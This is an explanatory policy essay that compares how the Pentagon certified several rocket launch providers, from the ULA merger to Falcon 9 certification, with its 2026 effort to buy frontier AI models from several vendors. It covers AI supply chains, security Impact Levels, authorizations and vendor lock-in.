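# Certifying several launch providers as a model for buying military AI from several vendors

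## How the Pentagon buys rocket launches and AI models

The US Department of Defense buys rocket launches and artificial intelligence from private companies, and in both markets it has at times had only one supplier. United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, launched nearly all the large military satellites from 2006 to 2015. By early 2026 the department's classified networks relied on a single frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time: Claude, from the company Anthropic. The Air Force dealt with its launch problem by certifying a rival company and dividing the work, and Pentagon officials now want several AI vendors as well. (The department currently styles itself the War Department under a 2025 executive order, though only Congress can change the legal name.)

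### What a launch order buys

A national security launch carries a military or intelligence satellite into orbit. These satellites relay communications, provide positioning and timing, watch for missile launches and track other objects in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, runs the National Security Space Launch program with the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency responsible for US spy satellites. The Navy and the Air Force are customers too. The government pays a company a fixed price to deliver a satellite to a particular orbit rather than buying the rocket, which the company builds and flies.

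The price of a launch is modest compared with the cost of losing its payload. In April 2025 Space Systems Command ordered seven launches from SpaceX for $845.8 million and two from ULA for $427.6 million, or about $121 million and $214 million apiece. When a Titan IVA exploded after leaving Cape Canaveral in August 1998, the rocket and its satellite together cost $1.44 billion. A frayed electrical harness caused the failure, according to FlightGlobal's *Frayed wire caused Titan failure*. An Air Force review put the losses from three Titan IV-related failures within a year and a half at nearly $3 billion, Getsy reported for the service's news agency. Five years before the 1998 explosion, according to SpaceNews, a hole burned through one of a Titan IV's solid-rocket motors 101 seconds into flight, and the Navy lost three ocean surveillance satellites.

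Replacing a satellite is also slow. The Space Force normally orders a launch about two years ahead, so even a spare satellite in storage might wait that long for a rocket.

Congress has written into law a policy of keeping at least two launch vehicles able to carry any national security payload. This policy is usually called assured access, which the U.S. Space Force has defined as at least two launch systems or families of launch systems. Because the definition counts rockets rather than companies, ULA could satisfy it alone with its two families, the Atlas V and the Delta IV. The two were not fully independent, since both used versions of the same upper-stage engine, the RL10. A serious defect in that engine could have grounded both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems.

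### Certification, contract, mission assignment

A company passes three separate gates before it launches a military satellite, and news reports often run them together.

Certification is the government's finding that a launch system meets set criteria and may compete for national security missions. Engineers from Space Systems Command observe flights, review the rocket's major subsystems and verify that satellite and rocket will fit together. A new company can choose among four paths, which require 2, 3, 6 or 14 flights. The fewer the flights, the more closely the government examines the design and the qualification tests. Certification does not come with money or missions. When the command certified ULA's newest rocket, the Vulcan, the U.S. Space Force's announcement, *US Space Force certifies United Launch Alliance Vulcan*, described the company as "eligible" to launch.

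The government can order launches under a sole-source contract, which goes to one supplier without competition. ("Sole source" also describes a need that only one supplier can meet.) It can also make a split award, which divides the purchase among suppliers in planned shares so that more than one stays in business. The April 2025 contracts for the most demanding missions were a split award. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025), planners expected to give SpaceX 28 missions, ULA 19 and Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, seven. Some contracts also have an on-ramp, a planned opportunity for new suppliers to join later. In March 2025 Rocket Lab and Stoke Space joined a parallel contract for less demanding missions through an on-ramp, on condition that they first complete a successful launch.

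A mission assignment is an order, placed under an existing contract, that gives one launch to one provider. A board that Space Systems Command runs with the NRO makes these assignments once a year.

A company can win a launch contract before its rocket is certified to fly missions under it. In April 2025 Blue Origin won a contract with an anticipated value of $2.4 billion, although its New Glenn rocket was not yet certified. That October the Space Force assigned seven missions, five to SpaceX and two to ULA. Blue Origin received none because New Glenn had not yet made the second flight that certification required, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force taps SpaceX, ULA for first set of critical launches* (2025).

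### From developer to soldier

Supplying an AI model to a military user involves more organizations than supplying a rocket launch. A developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. Training produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model, so most leading US developers keep their weights private, while others publish them. The hosting cloud, often a different company from the developer, runs the model on its computers. An integrator then builds the model into the software that soldiers use.

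In November 2024 Palantir, a data company that does much of its business with the military, announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The models ran on Amazon's cloud inside Palantir's AI platform, in an environment approved for secret data. On classified networks that platform feeds Maven Smart System, a map-based program for intelligence and targeting. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Specialized image-recognition models mark possible targets in drone and satellite footage. The language model lets an analyst ask questions in plain English, search for patterns across thousands of those detections and draft possible courses of action.

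Control of the Pentagon's AI is spread along the supply chain. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that Palantir owns Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Palantir's commercial customers can pick from a catalog of language models, but the choice on classified networks was far narrower. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained that connecting a new model to those networks takes a lot of work, so the department could not simply switch on a few others.

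The developer also keeps some control over its product after the sale. Under the terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company's models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it operates and updates. OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved, and the company may terminate the contract if the government breaks it. A launch provider's work on a mission ends soon after the satellite separates, but an AI developer's work continues for as long as anyone uses the model. During that time, the developer releases model updates that replace the deployed version and can change its behavior on tasks that worked before.

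The number of vendors on a list is therefore a poor guide to how many models a soldier could switch between. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael described the group as a mix of model companies and infrastructure companies. In launch buying, the closest equivalent to these agreements is the contract. Some of the eight were still finalizing details, and the Pentagon gave no date for the models' arrival, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

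### Security levels and authorizations

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which evaluates those services, defines four Impact Levels (2, 4, 5 and 6) in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The highest covers data classified up to Secret. But officials also refer to an Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as the level for highly restricted data.

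| Level | Data it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, without special controls | Public websites |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Google Workspace |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | Claude in Palantir's environment from November 2024 |
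| 7 (semi-official) | The most highly classified systems | Covered, along with level 6, by the agreements of May 2026 |

At level 6, the cloud must belong to the Defense Department or the federal government's community of users, and it must stand alone or connect only to Secret networks. Ordinary commercial data centers do not qualify, which partly explains why so few models were available at that level.

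A cloud service needs two approvals before a military office can use it. First, DISA grants the provider a provisional authorization, which confirms that the service meets the requirements for a given level. Google Cloud holds one for level 5, according to its *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. The office then has to obtain an authorization to operate for its own system. The glossary entry *authorization to operate* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines this as a senior official's decision to allow a system to run and explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls.

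That decision is about safeguards, so a commander cannot tell from it whether the model summarizes a field report correctly or invents a village. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to its tools for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Judging how well a model does a task is a separate exercise, and there is little public evidence of it. Michael told reporters in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This is a secondhand account of users' preferences from an official with a stake in the switch, and it cannot replace a test. OpenAI's contract cites a Pentagon directive that requires testing in realistic conditions,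 but that clause concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which would normally exclude an analyst's chat window.

Launch certification directly assesses whether a rocket will put a given kind of satellite where it needs to go. An authorization to operate is not equivalent because it doesn't assess performance directly, although officials and vendors describe both as approvals.

### Fine-tuning and vendor lock-in

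Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, which changes its weights. For example, dictation software comes trained on thousands of voices, and its owner then reads a few passages aloud to adapt it to a Glaswegian accent. Developers often fine-tune image-recognition models on pictures of the objects the models have to find. Classified fine-tuning uses classified data, and the resulting weights may be as sensitive as that data.

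Vendor lock-in is dependence on a supplier because switching would take too much time or money, or reduce performance too much. Somebody who owns six cordless tools that share one brand's batteries will probably buy that brand's drill next, even if a competitor makes a better one. With AI, the staff's habits, the instructions they have refined for one model and the software connections around it have the same effect. So does any fine-tuning, since the adjusted weights can't be transferred to a rival's model. The War Department has promised an architecture that prevents "AI vendor lock", but lock-in can occur at any link in the supply chain. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven would leave the department as dependent on Palantir as before.

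### How a single supplier becomes a problem

A supplier may become unable to deliver. Three Titan 4 launches in a row failed in 1998 and 1999. For AI, the cause could be an outage at the hosting cloud or something non-technical, such as a bankruptcy. After Google's contract on Project Maven ended in 2019, another company maintained the image-recognition algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020. Lawfare reports that the purchase ended the work.

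A supplier may also keep delivering but fall clearly behind its competitors. Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because the model might not have "kept up with the frontier", and the leader can change from month to month. Falling behind matters less for rockets, because an older rocket that still works puts the same satellite into the same orbit, though probably at a higher price, whereas an older model may do an analyst's task worse.

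A supplier may also refuse to allow a particular use. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. In 2026 Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes". Michael concluded that no single company should control the military's rules. Toh and Mullins think that adding vendors would not fix the deeper dependence on the tech industry, and they want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee AI, starting with the data systems.

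A second supplier protects against a failure if the same fault cannot disable both suppliers. If one supplier falls behind, a second helps only if users can move their work to it before the ranking changes again. If one supplier refuses a use, a second helps only if it would agree to that use, which is uncertain. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but publicly names the same two limits as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions.

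Which parts of the launch arrangement (certification, split awards, on-ramps and the freedom to move a satellite from one rocket to another) would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one AI vendor? And how much would they still help when developers update their models often, may tune them on classified data, and supply them to integrators who build them deep into other software?

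## How two launch suppliers became one, 1995 to 2013

The Air Force began the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle program in 1995 to replace its Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets with single-use rockets at least 25 percent cheaper to build and fly. Four companies drew up preliminary designs, and in December 1996 the Air Force kept two of them, Lockheed Martin and McDonnell Douglas (which became part of Boeing the next year). It still intended to pick one of the two and pay the whole development cost of about $1.5 billion.

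In November 1997 the Pentagon decided to keep both companies. Forecasters expected enough commercial satellites to support more than one American rocket maker, with private customers helping to pay for the factories and launch pads. Air Force officials estimated that the government would account for about a third of the market, so they offered each company $500 million, about a third of its development costs. The companies also said they needed roughly that much to earn a competitive return.

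In October 1998 the Air Force awarded each company its $500 million and split contracts for 28 launches, worth $2.03 billion, between them. Boeing won 19 of the launches for its Delta IV and Lockheed nine for its Atlas V, according to the Department of Defense. The arrangement depended on a forecast that the commercial launch market would grow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had warned that June that neither company would guarantee that its rocket would perform as required, so the Air Force was relying on their wish to profit from that market (GAO 1998).

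The commercial launch market collapsed. Boeing had built a factory in Decatur, Alabama, able to make 40 booster cores (the main bodies of rockets) a year, and had bought parts for 42. The program was still using those parts in 2011. Both companies had set their 1998 prices assuming that commercial customers would share the fixed costs, and both reported heavy losses. By the end of 2003, the program office expected to spend $13.3 billion more than its baseline of $18.8 billion. It attributed $7.8 billion of the increase to higher launch prices caused by the lack of commercial demand, according to GAO's *Defense Space Activities* (2004). Most of the rest came from wrong inflation assumptions and heavier satellites.

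### Boeing's penalty in 2003

In July 2003 the Air Force announced that Boeing had possessed thousands of pages of Lockheed's proprietary documents during the 1998 competition. It suspended three Boeing business units from new government contracts and moved seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed, which changed the split from 19–9 in Boeing's favor to 16–12 in Lockheed's. It also disqualified Boeing from three further launches. Satellite Today (2003) reported that the penalty could cost Boeing $1 billion in revenue.

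The Air Force could punish Boeing only as far as Lockheed was ready to take over its launches. Lockheed had no west coast pad for the Atlas V, so the Air Force let it upgrade one at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Moving the seven launches and supporting the Vandenberg pad cost the program $227 million. The Air Force also gave Boeing a new launch during the suspension, because no other company in the program could fly that mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* describes this as a "compelling need exception". When the Air Force eventually lifted the suspension, Under Secretary Peter Teets welcomed having two launch systems again as the way to assure access to space.

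### The merger

In 2004 the Air Force's under secretary told Congress that the service needed a strategy that would not push either Boeing or Lockheed into a "death spiral". In March 2005 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of paying the companies' fixed costs separately from the price of each launch. Two months later the companies announced that they would combine their government launch businesses in an equally owned joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). They estimated that it would save the government $100 million to $150 million a year.

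The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, had to review the deal. Michael Moiseyev, a senior FTC official, wrote to the Pentagon in July 2006 that the venture "unambiguously will create a monopoly", as quoted in MLex's *Lockheed-Boeing joint venture elicits warning from FTC's Moiseyev on monopoly concerns* (2006). In the same letter, FTC (2006) staff acknowledged that the Pentagon already planned to allocate launches between the two companies without competition, under a contract that reimbursed their costs.

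The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006) explains what the government would still lose if the two companies merged. The Pentagon could give any launch more than two years away to either company, so each had a reason to make its rocket more capable and reliable. The existing arrangement ran only to 2011, and price competition might have returned after that. A merger would also remove the government's option to hold a contest and keep the better rocket if it ever decided it no longer needed two.

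The Pentagon conceded part of this. The Department of Defense (2006) told the FTC that it usually opposed mergers that severely reduced competition, but that it saw a national security benefit in this one. A failed launch can destroy a satellite, and it delays later missions until engineers find and fix the cause. The Pentagon argued that one workforce assembling and launching more rockets each year would make fewer mistakes than two workforces with less practice, and that improvements to one rocket could be applied to the other. If that was right, dividing a small number of launches between two companies made both more likely to make mistakes.

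Kovacic (2007), in *Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, argued on behalf of three commissioners that national security required no special test, only the usual merger analysis of likely effects on price, quality and innovation. Reliability is a form of quality, so the FTC could have weighed the Pentagon's claim like any other, but it gave the department's view great weight. A later article in the George Mason Law Review, *Competition Policy Retrospective*, calls the Pentagon's recommendation the decisive factor.

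The commission voted 5–0 in October 2006 to allow the venture under a consent order, which is a legally binding settlement, and ULA began operating that December. The order did not try to restore competition between the two rocket makers. It dealt with ways in which ULA and its parents could use the monopoly against other companies:

- ULA had to give every maker of government satellites, including rivals of its parents such as Northrop Grumman, equal access to its engineers and technical information.
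- The Pentagon sometimes bought a satellite and its launch together, leaving the satellite maker to choose the rocket. In those cases Boeing and Lockheed had to consider other launch companies on equal terms, and they needed a compliance officer's approval to choose ULA.
- ULA, Boeing and Lockheed could not share other companies' confidential information, and ULA had to work in separate buildings from its parents.

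The Secretary of Defense appointed the compliance officer, so the department that had argued for the merger also policed it. In 2008 the officer gave ULA ten more months to separate its computer networks from those of its parent companies.

SpaceX, then trying to enter the market, objected that the FTC was relying on a claim the Pentagon had not substantiated. SpaceX also proposed that ULA give up at least part of its government subsidies. The FTC (2007) replied that this was unlikely to make up for the lost competition between Boeing and Lockheed.

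### Two rocket families in one company

The merger did not breach the assured access policy, because the law Congress enacted in November 2003, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, calls for "at least two space launch vehicles (or families of space launch vehicles)" rather than two companies. The FTC's own papers described the policy inconsistently. Its staff letter said the policy required two separate families of rockets, which ULA had, while its public analysis said the government interpreted the policy as requiring two independent providers, a requirement ULA did not meet.

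If an Atlas V failed, a Delta IV could still fly while engineers investigated. But some risks remained:

- Both rockets still depended on the RL10 engine. GAO had pointed out this risk in 2004, when the companies were still separate, so blocking the merger would not have removed it.
- The Atlas V's main engine, the RD-180, came only from Russia.
- Lockheed never built the heavy version of the Atlas V, so only the Delta IV Heavy could lift the heaviest satellites.

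The merger gave the two rockets more risks in common. ULA planned to move Atlas production from San Diego and Denver into Boeing's former Delta factory in Decatur, and it considered using a Delta manufacturing process on the Atlas. A strike or a fire in Decatur could then have stopped both production lines. A financial crisis at ULA would also have threatened both rockets, and if the company raised its prices, the government had no other supplier.

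The Pentagon's reliability argument also had a short-term weakness. ULA hoped about 30 percent of the Atlas production staff would move to Alabama, but Pentagon contract managers doubted it would retain even 10 percent. GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2008) cited a rule of thumb that three successful flights of a rocket configuration show a mature design and seven show a mature production process. Only three of the 15 Atlas V and Delta IV configurations had flown three times, and none had flown seven. Moving the factory and losing experienced workers could undo some of the progress toward maturity.

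### Was the merger reasonable?

The merger's supporters could point out that little price competition remained. The commercial market had failed, the Pentagon was covering both companies' fixed costs, and keeping two organizations would have meant paying for two sets of managers, engineers and factories to fly a handful of missions a year. No new competitor was nearly ready. The FTC estimated that developing a new rocket of this size took many years and more than a billion dollars, and the Pentagon would have wanted several validation flights before buying launches from SpaceX.

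The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, warned the Pentagon in a letter that the merger would suppress innovation as well as competition (POGO, 2006). Moiseyev thought the economic benefits were unlikely to outweigh the harm. The companies had produced the savings estimate, and the merger would be hard to reverse if the market recovered.

By early 2014 the Atlas V and Delta IV had made 67 consecutive successful launches. That count generously includes a June 2007 launch in which an Atlas V's upper stage shut down four seconds early and left a spy satellite in too low an orbit. The Air Force called it a success because it expected the satellite to do its job anyway. The record was still excellent, but it began in 2002, when the companies were rivals, so the merger does not fully explain it. On balance, combining the companies was a defensible way to keep two rockets in production,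 but the government's failure to track what its new monopoly supplier was spending is much harder to defend.

### Paying for the capability to launch

From 2006 to 2013 the Pentagon paid ULA through two kinds of contract. A launch services contract bought the rocket at a fixed price. A launch capability contract reimbursed ULA's costs, plus a fee, for engineers, launch pad overhead, propellant and transport from the factory. Officials called this workforce a "standing army" and paid for enough of it to support eight launches a year, regardless of how many rockets flew. The arrangement suited the Air Force because satellites often arrived late, and it could delay a launch without renegotiating the price. The National Taxpayers Union's *"3 ... 2 ... 1 ... Rip-Off!" Taxpayer Group Blasts Boeing/Lockheed Launch Vehicle Plan* called the payments a subsidy of half a billion dollars a year.

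The drawback was that nobody in the government knew what a launch cost. ULA did not have to divide its capability costs among missions, even those, such as propellant, that clearly belonged to one flight. When it sold a launch to NASA or a commercial customer, it repaid the Pentagon only a small amount, loosely based on 30 days' use of a launch pad. Because the Pentagon reimbursed its costs, ULA had little reason to cut them.

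The FTC had expected regulation to take the place of competition in setting ULA's prices. Regulation required good cost data, but in 2007 the Pentagon gave up much of what it had. It moved the program into "sustainment", a phase with lighter oversight, which ended regular cost reports until March 2012. It also waived its right to certified cost data from 104 of Boeing's subcontractors, whose orders were worth more than $1.4 billion. Government auditors gave an adverse opinion on every ULA pricing proposal they reviewed and found between 20 and 60 percent of the costs unsupported or questionable, according to GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2011).

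Spending rose sharply over these years, as figures in GAO's *The Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle Competitive Procurement* (2014) show:

| Year | Program funding | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $741 million | 3 |
| 2008 | $1.60 billion | 4 |
| 2010 | $1.60 billion | 8 |
| 2012 | $3.13 billion | 9 |
| 2013 | $2.25 billion | 11 |

Between 2006 and 2012 funding more than quadrupled while launches tripled, so the busier schedule explains much, but not all, of the increase. Dividing funding by launches does not give a reliable price per launch, because the Air Force pays for rockets well before they fly. Engines were one of the main causes of rising cost. In a 2010 review, the Air Force and the NRO expected the price of the Delta IV's main engine to quadruple but could not find out why.

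### The 36-core purchase

By 2010 the Pentagon estimated that launch prices were rising at an unsustainable rate. Officials blamed unpredictable orders, which left suppliers with idle factories, and proposed to buy eight booster cores a year from ULA for five years. ULA said it needed that many orders to keep production steady.

The evidence for this plan was poor. The Pentagon relied partly on a survey that ULA sent to its suppliers with a cover letter stating that the goal was to "justify" a new buying strategy. The questionnaire suggested four risks, which ULA then presented as the suppliers' top concerns. "We wanted certain answers," a ULA official told GAO. Neither the program office nor ULA could explain why the commitment should last five years. Eight cores a year also looked like too many, since from 2005 to 2009 the program never flew more than 44 percent of the launches planned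 for a year.

In 2012 the Air Force announced a smaller version. It would buy 36 cores from ULA without competition and open 14 other missions to competition, SpaceNews reported. The Pentagon and ULA signed the contract in December 2013, though GAO counted 35 cores in it. SpaceX sued over the purchase the following year. The contract covered launch capability as well as rockets, and officials estimated that it would save $4.4 billion compared with the president's 2012 budget request. That request was drawn up when officials expected prices to keep climbing, so some of the saving may reflect a high forecast.

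By then the Pentagon had much better data on engine and subcontractor costs, which strengthened its negotiating position. GAO thought the prospect of competition had probably helped too, although the Air Force had not yet certified any rival to ULA.

The capability payments still favored ULA in the coming contest. Because the government had already paid for eight launches' worth of staff and facilities each year, ULA could bid only the extra cost of one more rocket, while a newcomer had to cover all its own costs. Newcomers also had an advantage, because they could compete for the 14 missions without first developing a heavy rocket. In November 2015 Congress ordered the Air Force to end the capability arrangement by the end of 2019 for contracts using rockets with Russian engines, and by the end of 2020 for those using rockets with American engines.

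## The certification of Falcon 9, 2011 to 2016

The Air Force had to certify SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket before the company could win any of the missions that the service had opened to competition. There was little precedent, because in the 1990s the Air Force had let Boeing and Lockheed compete before either had finished designing its rocket. In October 2011 the Air Force, the NRO and NASA agreed on a joint strategy for certifying newcomers, and later that month the Air Force issued its own version, the New Entrant Certification Guide. The strategy and the guide both followed a policy that NASA had used since 1999.

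### Trading flights for scrutiny

NASA sorts satellites into four classes, from D (cheap and easy to replace) to A (costly, complex and nationally important), and rockets into three risk categories. A Class D satellite can launch on a rocket that has never flown, but a Class A satellite needs a rocket in Category 3, the lowest-risk category.

The four certification paths all lead to Category 3. The table in *Coordinated Strategy Among the United States Air Force, the National Reconnaissance Office*, which the three agencies signed in 2011, sets out what government engineers examine on each:

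| Successful flights | Scrutiny by government engineers |
|---|---|
| 14 in a row | No factory audits or independent analysis of the rocket |
| 6, at least 3 in a row | Factory and quality audits, independent analysis and a design certification review |
| 3, at least 2 in a row | Audits and independent analysis, review boards on the subsystems and launch pad, full acceptance test results, and a diagram tracing possible causes of failure across the whole rocket |
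| 2 in a row | Audits and independent analysis, acceptance of each major design review from the first requirements onward, verification of test results, and a check of the finished hardware against its design |

On every route, the engineers also study the flight data, evaluate the design's reliability and confirm that the rocket meets the launch site's safety rules.

Under the 14-flight route, the agencies treat 14 straight successes as demonstrating 95 percent reliability with 50 percent confidence, because a rocket that succeeds 95 percent of the time has about a 49 percent chance of completing 14 flights without a failure (0.95 to the 14th power). Two straight successes are much weaker evidence, since a rocket that fails one time in five would succeed twice in a row 64 percent of the time.

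The Air Force wanted a design reliability of 98 percent for national security missions. A company would need about 35 straight successes to demonstrate that through flights alone with 50 percent confidence. No newcomer could fly that often before its first military contract, so government engineers had to get the rest of their evidence from drawings, tests and factory visits.

The agencies kept the right to tailor these routes. Blue Origin later chose a four-flight path for New Glenn, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin halfway through 4-flight certification to allow launch of national security*, although the guide lists no four-flight option.

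Newcomers had few chances to gain experience by launching less valuable satellites first, because the Air Force put nearly all national security satellites in Class A and had no process for reconsidering a satellite's class. Officials told auditors that relabeling a mission as less critical would carry a stigma, according to GAO's *Launch Services New Entrant Certification Guide* (2013). The Air Force did set aside two research missions for newcomers, and it counted commercial launches toward certification if they used a rocket identical to the one being certified.

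Four companies were seeking certification in early 2013. All four told GAO they were satisfied with the guide but objected to related requirements. They had to be able to launch from both Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg, lift at least 20,000 pounds to low orbit, and attach satellites to an upright rocket even if they had designed it for loading on its side. In July 2012 the Air Force had also revised its technical standard for connecting satellites to rockets, working with ULA and not inviting the newcomers to comment. Of the four, only SpaceX had gained a certificate by 2020.

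### The agreement and the three flights

SpaceX submitted a statement of intent for the Falcon 9 in February 2012 and hoped for certification by late 2013. The company and the Air Force then had to negotiate a certification plan listing the evidence SpaceX would supply. In June 2013 they signed a cooperative research and development agreement, which let SpaceX share proprietary designs with government engineers and obliged the Air Force to protect them. The agreement covered one version, the Falcon 9 v1.1, and required at least three successful flights, Garges wrote in *SMC Enters into Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with SpaceX* for the Space and Missile Systems Center, the Air Force office that then bought launches.

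SpaceX flew the three missions in just over three months, on September 29 and December 3, 2013, and January 6, 2014. The Space and Missile Systems Center accepted the September flight in February and the other two in July, according to its *SpaceX Falcon 9 v1.1 Flights Deemed Successful* (2014). The Air Force took about twice as long to accept the third flight as SpaceX took to make all three. The design reviews, audits and independent analysis continued for another ten months.

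### The lawsuit over ULA's contract

On April 28, 2014, SpaceX sued the government in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over federal contracts. It asked the court to stop the Air Force from buying any more single-core rockets from ULA without competition. The request excluded heavier launches, which need three cores, because Falcon 9 could not perform them.

SpaceX argued in its *Complaint* (2014) that it was already qualified to compete for contracts. It relied on a written promise from January 2013 by Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, that newcomers could compete as soon as they delivered the data from their last certification flight. SpaceX had delivered that data by March 2014. The Air Force had finalized the big ULA contract less than 20 days before SpaceX's last certification flight. SpaceX also estimated that it could do the same work for about $100 million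 a launch, while the Air Force was budgeting an average of $400 million for ULA. The estimate was untested, since SpaceX had not yet launched anything under the program.

The government replied that SpaceX had complained too late. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Portions of Plaintiff's Complaint* (2014), the government had posted the request for ULA's proposal to an online library for prospective bidders in April 2012, and SpaceX did not object for two years. The Air Force had also announced in January 2012 that it didn't expect SpaceX to be able to compete until fiscal year 2016. In Aviation Week's *Amid SpaceX Protest, USAF Defends Sole-Source EELV Strategy*, Lieutenant General C.R. Davis defended the purchase as a good deal for taxpayers.

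The timing argument was reasonable under procurement law, because an agency needs to hear objections before it signs a contract, but it put a newcomer in a difficult position. In April 2012 SpaceX had not yet flown the version of Falcon 9 that the Air Force would certify, so it could hardly have argued that it was ready to bid. By the time it could make that case, the Air Force had promised ULA years of work.

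Judge Susan Braden never ruled on the main dispute. She ordered mediation in July 2014, with former attorney general John Ashcroft as mediator. That December, Congress told the Pentagon to open one more launch to competition in fiscal year 2015, and another by 2017 if it could do so without breaching ULA's contract. ULA argued that Congress had approved the contract by doing so. Braden (2015) rejected this argument in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. v. USA*, noting that Congress could not have known what SpaceX was alleging because the court records were under seal.

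SpaceX and the Air Force settled SpaceX's lawsuit on January 23, 2015. SpaceX dropped its claims and ULA kept its contract. The Air Force promised to work with SpaceX to finish certification and to hold competitions as it certified more companies. The detailed terms stayed sealed, but the settlement depended on SpaceX completing certification, according to *SpaceX Ends Lawsuit, Settles With Air Force for Future Launch Bids* (Fernholz, 2015). The Air Force had missed its own December 2014 deadline for certifying the Falcon 9.

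### Why certification ran late

That January the Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, ordered an independent review of the delay. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that advises the Pentagon, assembled the panel. Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, led it. The panel published its first findings in March.

Welch blamed both sides, as Shalal (2015) reported in *U.S. Air Force overstepped bounds in SpaceX certification*. Certification was meant to show that SpaceX could meet the overall requirements for launching military satellites, with a closer examination to follow before each launch. Air Force engineers instead treated it as a detailed design review. They dictated changes to the rocket and even to the company's organization, and they raised more than 400 issues for SpaceX to resolve. SpaceX had assumed that its earlier flights would be enough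 and had not expected to resolve any issues. Welch called the result "the worst of all worlds" because the Air Force was pressing a commercial rocket into a government mold and losing the benefits of buying commercially.

Some of the unfinished work was substantial, though. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AF releases results of Space Launch Process review* (2015), the items remaining in March mainly concerned the second-stage engine, the fairing (the shell that protects the satellite during the climb) and contamination control. A fault in any of these could ruin a mission.

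The Air Force accepted Welch's recommendations and amended its agreement with SpaceX within weeks. Engineers had previously tried to settle every question about the Falcon 9 before the company could bid. Under the amended agreement, the commander of the Space and Missile Systems Center could grant certification while some work remained open, provided both sides had approved a plan for finishing it. The center's *SMC and SpaceX Formally Amend CRADA* (2015) describes the new standard for certification as SpaceX's demonstrated ability to design, produce, qualify and deliver its launch system.

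Welch's panel finished its full report that spring. It proposed four separate stages: deciding whether a company is eligible, qualifying its launch system, certifying the system and clearing each flight. It also concluded that the Air Force should let newcomers bid before finishing certification, according to Via Satellite's *IDA Finishes Review of Air Force's Launch Vehicle Certification Procedure* (2015). The Air Force had already begun letting the commander admit a bidder that looked likely to finish certification in time for the launch. Blue Origin's 2025 contract, which it won before New Glenn was certified, fits this approach.

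The panel also thought the Air Force had become too cautious. Nobody had originally expected every national security launch to succeed, but after a decade without an acknowledged failure, that had become the standard. Welch recommended something closer to NASA's certification practice, which used fewer people, relied more on the company's own engineers and included less independent testing. According to SpaceNews, which obtained the report, the panel also saw no assurance that two launch companies could both make a profit after certification. It thought the Air Force might have to guarantee one of them a number of launches to keep two families of rockets in service.

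### The certificate of May 2015

The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 in May 2015, three years and three months after SpaceX submitted its statement of intent. The Air Force reported in *Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center Certifies SpaceX for National Security* that it had assigned 150 people to the work and spent more than $60 million. That was about 4 percent of what a Titan IVA explosion had cost in 1998, so the spending would have paid for itself if it prevented one such loss.

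ULA's Vulcan rocket went through the same process a decade later, and the U.S. Space Force published comparable figures:

| | Falcon 9 | Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| Certification agreement | June 2013 | September 2016 |
| Certified | May 2015 | March 2025 |
| Criteria | 125 | 52 |
| Separate tasks | More than 2,800 | More than 180 |
| Certification flights | 3 | 2 |
| Payload interface checks | 160 | 60 |
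| Subsystem reviews | 21 | 18 |
| Audits | 700 | 114 |

Vulcan took eight and a half years to certify, but this is weak evidence of how strict the Space Force was, because ULA was still developing the rocket when it signed the agreement. Falcon 9 v1.1, by contrast, flew within four months of SpaceX signing.

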